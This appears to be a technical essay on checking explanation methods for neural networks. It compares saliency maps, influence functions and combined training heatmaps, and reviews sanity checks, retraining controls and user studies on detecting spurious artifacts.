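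*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) uses this formula to explain why influence scores become more fragile as the number of input features grows. Tiny changes to each of 150,000 pixel values can add up to a large change in the gradient if their effects all point the same way. Recomputing the ranking after adding faint random noise is a simple check for ordinary instability, but it won't detect vulnerability to a deliberate attack, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

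### Heatmaps that survive a randomized model

The gradient can be misleading even when the training example is right, as the ridge regression example showed. Noise in the map is easier to detect, because two SmoothGrad maps of the same image, computed with different random noise, should look nearly the same. If they don't, the map needs to be averaged over more noisy copies of the image.

But a stable map may not reflect what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed its saliency maps. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU unit, produced nearly the same map from a random network as from a trained one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with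 Grad-CAM. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, also produced very similar pictures.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. If a saliency map looks the same for these networks as for networks trained on the true labels, it can't explain the relationship between images and labels, because the shuffled data has none.

After the model's weights were randomized, the signed scores from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost no correlation with the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible. The outline remained largely because both methods multiply by the input, which keeps a white digit on a black background visible even if every weight is random. A heatmap of absolute values hides the change in sign, so a person comparing two maps by eye may miss it.

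Later work found the test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. If a photograph has only one prominent object, a good saliency map and an edge detector may highlight many of the same pixels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomization, but that the outcome also depends on how the random weights are chosen.

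A training heatmap should depend on the test input as well as the model, so randomizing the model is only part of the check. The other part is to keep the training example fixed and replace the test gradient with one from an unrelated input, or with a random vector of the same length. If the heatmap barely changes, it mostly reflects the training example, as the nearly identical gorilla heatmaps did. Bacha and George cite a randomization result in favour of the gradient cosine, but that result concerns the ranking of examples, so it doesn't replace this check.

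### The pixel-insertion test

Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted pixels matter for the test image. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and held out the other 10%. For each of 50 test images, they selected the 20 held-out images with the highest gradient cosine and computed their heatmaps.

They then kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a held-out image and replaced the rest with the dataset's average value. They took one gradient step on this masked image and measured the change in the test image's loss. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen pixels. A negative number in the table means the test loss fell.

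| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Highlighted pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

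The highlighted pixels did better than random ones up to 60%, which is evidence that the maps contain some information. But the difference at 70% was not significant, and about half of the largest difference, at 20%, arose because the random pixels raised the test loss.

The whole image lowered the loss more than any selection did. The highlighted pixels therefore don't contain everything useful in the image, although the masking itself may also do some harm.

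The random control is also rather weak. SmoothGrad tends to highlight connected regions, while randomly chosen pixels are scattered. Part of the difference may arise only because a convolutional network can use connected patches more easily. Random patches of the same size and shape would test this. Another good control would be a heatmap of the same training image computed for a different test image, which would show whether the pixels matter specifically for this prediction.

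The test takes a single gradient step on images the network has never trained on, although the paper describes it as "masking training images and retraining". It therefore measures what the network could learn next from an image rather than what it learned from its training set. The test is also close to the calculation behind the heatmap, since the gradient cosine measures how well a step on one image would help the network on another.

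The intervals are calculated as if the 1,000 pairs of images were independent, but each test image appears in 20 of them. If results for the same test image have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as $1000/(1 + 19 \times 0.2) \approx 208$ independent ones. The intervals should then be about 2.2 times as wide. The differences at 10% and 50% would no longer be significant, but the difference at 20% still would be. Averaging the 20 results for each test image and analysing the 50 averages would avoid the need to guess this correlation.

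### Editing the highlighted part and retraining

A stronger test changes the highlighted parts in the actual training data and trains the model again:

1. Choose several test inputs, and for each a group of influential training examples. A single example will rarely have a measurable effect.
2. Make one copy of the training set in which the highlighted words or pixels of these examples are masked. Keep the labels.
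3. Make another copy in which an equally large random part of the same examples is masked. For images, use a patch of the same shape. For text, mask the same number of words, and match them for how common they are.
4. Train a model on each copy, using the same set of seeds for both, and compare the probability they give to the original prediction.

With $S$ seeds, the result is the average difference

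$$D = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(p_s^{\text{random}} - p_s^{\text{highlighted}}\big),$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of the original prediction after training with seed $s$. For supportive training examples, $D$ should be positive. Suppose five seeds give differences of 0.08, 0.05, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.09. The average is 0.07, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.11, so the highlighted parts mattered more than the random ones in this case.

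Masking the random parts is necessary because the mask itself can become an artifact. If it appears mainly in toxic tweets, the model may learn that it indicates toxicity. Both copies of the training set contain the same number of masks, so comparing them cancels out much of this effect.

A second control can test whether the influential examples matter more than others with the same feature. For the exclamation mark in "shut up!", researchers can remove exclamation marks from the influential tweets in one copy of the training data and from the same number of other toxic tweets in another. If models trained on the two copies give the same result, the original model learned from exclamation marks in general, and the explanation shouldn't single out particular tweets.

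Koh and Liang came close to this test when they edited training images and retrained the top layer of their network, but they designed the edits to change predictions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues edited only the inputs to an already trained model.

With two copies of the training set and five seeds, the test takes ten training runs. This is practical for a BERT classifier but not for a large language model. A version that needs less compute would start from a saved checkpoint and repeat only a short stretch of training, like the windows that Lee and colleagues validated. But it could support claims only about that stretch.

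### Patterns in a handful of examples

The last source of error is the reader, who may see a pattern in a few highlighted examples when it arose by chance. Suppose 30% of all training texts have some feature, such as a question mark. There is a 16% chance that at least three of five randomly chosen texts have it. A reader who looks for 20 independent features, each equally common, has a 97% chance of finding at least one of them in at least three of the five texts.

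Readers can see patterns in the heatmaps of influential training examples that don't explain the prediction. Mixing in heatmaps of random training examples with the same label can guard against this. The reader writes down the suspected pattern as a rule, and someone else counts how often the rule holds in influential and random examples for new test inputs. If it holds equally often in both groups, the pattern doesn't explain the prediction.

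It also helps to count how often the pattern appears among the most harmful examples. In the arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues found worked examples and isolated facts over-represented at both ends of the ranking. Someone who read only the helpful end would have concluded that these types of text generally helped, although their average scores were close to zero. Deleting whole types of text gave a clearer answer. The model solved none of the 200 test problems without worked examples and 126 without isolated facts, compared with 148 after random deletion.

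Readers can also miss a real pattern. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artifacts in film reviews and showed training heatmaps to nine graduate students who had worked with similar models. The students could also try their own inputs on the model, but they identified the artifacts with an average accuracy of 47%. Not finding an artifact in the heatmaps is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

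### Checklist

1. Write down the label, sign convention and model layers behind the influence scores.
2. Look for training examples that keep appearing for unrelated test inputs.
3. Remove the top-ranked group and retrain, with random examples of the same labels as a control.
4. Repeat the attribution on a model trained with another seed.
5. Recompute the heatmap with random weights and with an unrelated test gradient. It should change in both cases.
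6. Show signed scores, and compare maps by correlation as well as by eye.
7. Count the suspected pattern in random and harmful examples, using new test inputs.
8. Edit the feature in test inputs to see whether the model relies on it.
9. Before claiming that the model learned from the highlighted part, edit that part in the training data and retrain over several seeds, with an equally large random edit as a control.

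## Comparison with saliency alone and influence alone

A training heatmap takes more work to compute and check than a saliency map or a list of influential training examples, so it should show something neither of them does. How much it can add depends partly on whether the two simpler methods agree.

### Whether saliency and influence agree

Han and colleagues studied this with the BERT classifiers and test inputs from their removal check on sentiment analysis and inference. From each test input, they picked three words by saliency score: the one that most supported the prediction, the one that counted most against it, and one with a median score.

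The first experiment averaged the influence scores of the training examples that contained each word. It used only examples with the predicted label, because a word in an example with the opposite label affects the prediction less directly. In sentiment analysis, the examples that contained the most supportive word generally had more influence than the others. In natural language inference, they generally had less.

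The second experiment is the word-deletion test described earlier. The full results show how many of the 10 and the 100 most influential training examples stayed on the list.

| Deleted word | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | Inference, top 10 | Inference, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most opposed | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

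Han and colleagues expected that deleting the word that most supported a prediction would change the list of influential training examples the most, because the deletion may change the prediction. This held for sentiment analysis. In natural language inference, deleting the word that most opposed the prediction changed the list more, although it should only have made the model more confident. They conclude that saliency and influence functions agree on sentiment but could give very different explanations for inference.

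The disagreement appears narrower in the table. In both tasks, deleting a word with an extreme saliency score changed the list much more than deleting a word with a median score. So saliency found words that affect the ranking in the inference task, but the sign of the score didn't predict which of them affected it most.

The two experiments also differ in their test data. The sentiment sentences came from the same dataset as the training examples, but the inference model was trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Repeating the experiments on ordinary MNLI pairs would show whether the task or the unusual test data caused the disagreement.

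Word overlap could explain much of it. In one HANS pair, the first sentence says in the passive voice that the manager was encouraged by the secretary, and the second says the same thing in the active voice. One of the most supportive training examples was "Because you're having fun" followed by the same sentence again. It shares no words with the test pair, but its two sentences overlap completely, as the test pair's do. If the model learned to rely on overlap, the training examples that taught it this could contain any words, so looking in them for the test pair's most salient word would be the wrong way to measure agreement.

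### Measuring a suspected pattern without a heatmap

Influence scores can test for such a pattern without saliency if someone already suspects it. Han and colleagues computed the word overlap of every training example and fitted a curve to its relationship with influence on one test input:

$$\text{overlap}_i \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 I_i + \beta_2 I_i^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the standardised influence score of training example $i$. A positive $\beta_2$ means that overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. They look at both ends because training examples that oppose a prediction can also have the pattern.

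On HANS, the average $\beta_2$ was about 0.0033, so the squared term adds 0.33 to the expected overlap rate at an influence score of 10 standard deviations. On 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, the average was 0.00065, which adds 0.065. The model seems to draw on training examples with high overlap mainly when the test pair also has high overlap.

The researchers then added "not" to the second sentence of HANS pairs, so it no longer followed from the first. The overlap coefficient fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. The influential training examples thus changed in the expected direction when the test pair contained a different cue.

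The overlap coefficient was almost the same whether the model predicted that the second sentence followed from the first (0.00328) or that it didn't (0.00330), so it can't show which predictions depended on the overlap. Han and colleagues accept this limit, calling an artifact's presence in influential examples "necessary" but not "sufficient" for concluding that the model used it.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the later comparison by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which the top examples by influence alone had barely more overlap than random ones. The results may differ because that comparison used only last-layer gradients and looked at one end of the ranking. This kind of count is informative only if the ranking can detect the pattern.

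### Film ratings and word overlap

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the combined method with saliency alone and influence alone on two known artifacts. The first is the rating, such as "8/10", that some IMDB film reviews contain. A classifier can predict the sentiment from the rating without understanding the review.

They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100, all of which contained a rating. To confirm that the model used the ratings, they replaced each rating $r$ with $10 - r$, which changed 34% of the predictions. They then checked whether each method ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens for a review.

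The second artifact is word overlap. The researchers trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and looked at HANS pairs that it wrongly classified as entailment. A method succeeded if the top token it highlighted in a training example appeared in both sentences of that example. Every word in the second sentence of a HANS pair also appears in the first, so a saliency map of the test pair can't single out the pattern, and the researchers did not score saliency alone.

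| Method | IMDB ratings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| PMI | 20.0% | – |
| Competency score | 0.0% | – |
| Gradient saliency | 64.0% | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 78.0% | – |
| Relative influence | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence + gradient | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence + Integrated Gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| Relative influence + word classifier | 48.0% | – |
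| Euclidean distance + gradient | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Euclidean distance + Integrated Gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| Euclidean distance + word classifier | 99.0% | – |

On IMDB, relative influence with gradient saliency beat Integrated Gradients, the better saliency method, by 20 points, which is too large a lead to be chance. But the choice of components matters just as much. Integrated Gradients beat the plain gradient when used alone but did worse in both combinations. The four IMDB combinations that use saliency average 78%, the same as Integrated Gradients alone, so picking one of them without knowing the results would give no improvement on average.

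The 0% for relative influence also makes influence alone look worse than it is. The researchers chose words from the influential reviews by giving every token equal importance and counting occurrences. Words like "the" will almost always have the highest counts, whatever reviews the ranking returns.

The word classifier is a better way to find words that distinguish influential reviews, and it doesn't use saliency either. Although the paper groups it with the combined methods, it ranks whole reviews and then counts words. It achieved the best result in the table, 99%, with Euclidean distance, but only 48% with relative influence, so it isn't reliably better than saliency. Still, the IMDB results don't show that a method has to score the parts of training examples to find the ratings.

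The comparison with saliency is also uneven, because each saliency map could reveal the rating only from a single test review, while the combined methods counted the top tokens from 1,000 training reviews. Counting the salient tokens across all 100 test reviews might also have ranked the ratings at the top, since they already appeared in most of the individual maps.

A method could also score 100% on this test without explaining individual predictions, by returning the same list containing "10" for every review. But reversing the rating left 66% of the predictions unchanged, so the rating may not have decided the outcome in many of these reviews. The test measures whether a method can reveal that the artifact exists somewhere in the training data, which is still useful for cleaning a dataset.

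All 100 test reviews contain the artifact, which favours every method that starts from those reviews. The experiment also doesn't test the main theoretical advantage of training heatmaps, their ability to show features missing from the test input, because the artifact is never missing.

On word overlap, adding saliency to relative influence raised detection only from 32.0% to 37.9% or 39.5%. The large gains, to 71.6% or 80.9%, came with Euclidean distance, which measures similarity rather than influence. The table has no result for Euclidean distance with equally weighted tokens, so it doesn't show how much of these gains is due to saliency. In the earlier comparison of rankings, Euclidean distance and relative influence returned training examples with almost the same overlap. If that was also true here, saliency probably accounts for much of the gain.

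A method that tends to highlight common words will score well on the overlap test, because words such as "the" and "is" often appear in both sentences by chance. Counting only nouns, verbs and adjectives would be stricter. The overlap test also checks for only one shared highlighted word, but a reader would need to see several before noticing the pattern.

### Word counts as a baseline

PMI and the competency score, a related word statistic, each produce one list for the whole training set, so their IMDB results mean that one of PMI's top five words was a number and none of the competency score's were. But the competency score's top ten included ratings, so a reader who checked ten words instead of five would have found the artifact without computing any gradients.

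PMI is known to overrate rare words. If half of the reviews are positive, a word that appears only in positive reviews has a PMI of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest possible value. A word that occurs once in the dataset can therefore rank above a rating that occurs in hundreds of reviews, 95% of them positive, which has a PMI of $\log 1.9 \approx 0.64$. A simple correction is to ignore words with few occurrences.

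A 2026 comparison by Ravuru and Srivastava shows that word counts can be useful in practice. They used several methods to find suspicious patterns in CivilComments, then retrained the last layer of a BERT toxicity classifier on data in which each pattern was equally common for both labels. They divided comments into 16 groups by toxicity label and by which of eight demographic identities was mentioned, and measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest.

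Ordinary training achieved 59.0% on the worst group. Using the top ten PMI words raised this to about 65%, though results varied a lot between seeds. Keeping only the PMI words that passed further statistical tests raised it to 68.2%, and using patterns found by UNMASK, the paper's own method, raised it to 71.8%. But with a different technique for reducing bias, PMI words gave 69.3% and UNMASK only 66.0%. None of the methods in this comparison used saliency or influence, so we don't know whether training heatmaps would have found better patterns.

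The same study also shows the limits of word counts. In two sentiment datasets, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns strongly associated with a label. When they edited the texts to remove the words but keep the sentiment, the classifier's predictions hardly changed for any of the 13. The words were associated with the label because they express sentiment, which the classifier is meant to predict.

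### What users found with each method

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also compared training heatmaps with the two simpler methods in their study with nine graduate students. The planted artifacts included neutral adjectives inserted into positive reviews and gendered pronouns, with male pronouns appearing only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. The artifacts no longer indicated the label in the test reviews, so a model that relied on them made mistakes.

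Each student completed three tasks, each with a different explanation method and kind of artifact. They saw explanations for ten reviews the model had misclassified, could query the model, and then named the most likely artifacts and the label that went with each.

| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Correct label for them | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
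| Integrated Gradients | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Relative influence + gradient | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Lists of whole training reviews hardly helped, and the researchers report that most students gave up on them early. Film reviews are long, so a neutral adjective is easy to overlook. Highlighting the training reviews made a large difference.

The advantage over saliency is less certain. With nine students per method, the 15.4-point difference is equivalent to about 1.4 students finding every artifact instead of none. Some kinds of artifact may also have been easier to find than others, and with random pairing and so few students, one method could easily have got more of the easy ones. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

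Students with the combined explanation also spent 23% more time and made 29% more queries than those with saliency alone. The extra queries may have helped them directly, because students can test a suspicious word by trying it on the model. A group with access to the model but no explanation would have shown how much people can find through queries alone.

Another useful control would have been to show students an ordinary saliency map next to a plain list of influential reviews. Without it, we can't tell whether the students benefited from seeing scores for parts of the training reviews or from having both saliency and influence information.

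### When nobody knows what to look for

The students knew they were looking for specific words associated with a label, but a person checking a new model often doesn't know what kind of artifact to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but they tested saliency and influence functions separately.

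Researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They included a model in the comparison as "spurious" if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as "normal" if it did so for fewer than 10%.

When the test image contained the tag, saliency maps from the spurious models usually highlighted it, but maps from the normal models often did too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dogs, plain-gradient maps scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model used it. For hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56, so the maps were only slightly more informative.

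A conspicuous feature can get a high saliency score because of how it looks. *Feature salience* (2026) supports this by comparing models trained on images in which a watermark indicated the class with models trained on images in which it didn't. This difference in training explained at most 3% of the variation in how much importance saliency methods gave the watermark. For most methods, inverting the colours of the images reversed the watermark's effect on the scores. Training heatmaps use the same gradients, so they may also highlight features because of how they look.

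Saliency maps couldn't reveal the tag when the test image didn't contain it. None of the saliency methods reliably detected the blurred background, even in images that had it.

Influence functions did better when the test image contained the signal. For the spurious models, more of the top training images then contained it too. But Adebayo and colleagues point out that someone has to know the signal to choose such a test image and to recognise what the training images have in common.

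They also scored the rankings by the share of top training images with the same class as the test image, but warned that this measure can create false confidence. In Bacha and George's sheep experiment, for example, the influential training images of sheep with red squares would pass this test, even though they reveal the artifact that caused the error.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers. TCAV scores how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes.

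| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious model. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was one point lower for the spurious model than for the normal model, but still in the middle of the scale. With influence functions, the median was the same for both models, so the list of training images didn't help participants tell them apart. This agrees with the student study, in which plain influential examples were also the least useful explanation.

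Training heatmaps might have helped the participants notice a tag in the influential images. They would be less likely to help with a blurred background, because highlighting the background doesn't show what is unusual about it. Research from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled this. Bacha and George's main numerical test, for example, compares their heatmaps with random pixels, not with ordinary saliency maps or unhighlighted training images.

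### When one method is enough

Pezeshkpour and colleagues list five artifacts from their case studies: film ratings, word overlap, punctuation in the hate-speech data, other specific tokens in the same data, and the form of the question in BoolQ. By their assessment, the combination could reveal all five, saliency alone could reveal the three that consist of single tokens, and influence alone could reveal the two that are patterns. None of the five required the combination, but someone who used only saliency or only influence would have missed at least two.

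Saliency alone is enough when the suspected feature appears in the test input and the question is whether the model relies on it. Han and colleagues likewise suggest that simple saliency methods may suffice for tasks such as sentiment analysis, where single words often decide the label. A saliency map takes little computation, but even when it looks convincing, an edit to the feature is still needed to test the result, because conspicuous features attract high scores.

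Influence alone is enough when the goal is to find whole training examples, such as mislabelled ones, or when the examples are short enough to read in full. It is also enough when researchers can write the pattern as a rule and count it, as Han and colleagues did with word overlap. If a word count already reveals the artifact, researchers don't need a ranking to find it, but they still have to test whether the model relies on it.

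The combination is most useful when the feature is missing from the test input, when influential examples are too long to read without highlights, or when the user needs to know which part of a training example mattered. Researchers could test the first case directly with the film reviews by deleting the ratings from the test reviews, so that no saliency map of those reviews could show them. They could then check whether heatmaps of the influential training reviews still highlight ratings more often than heatmaps of random reviews with the same label.
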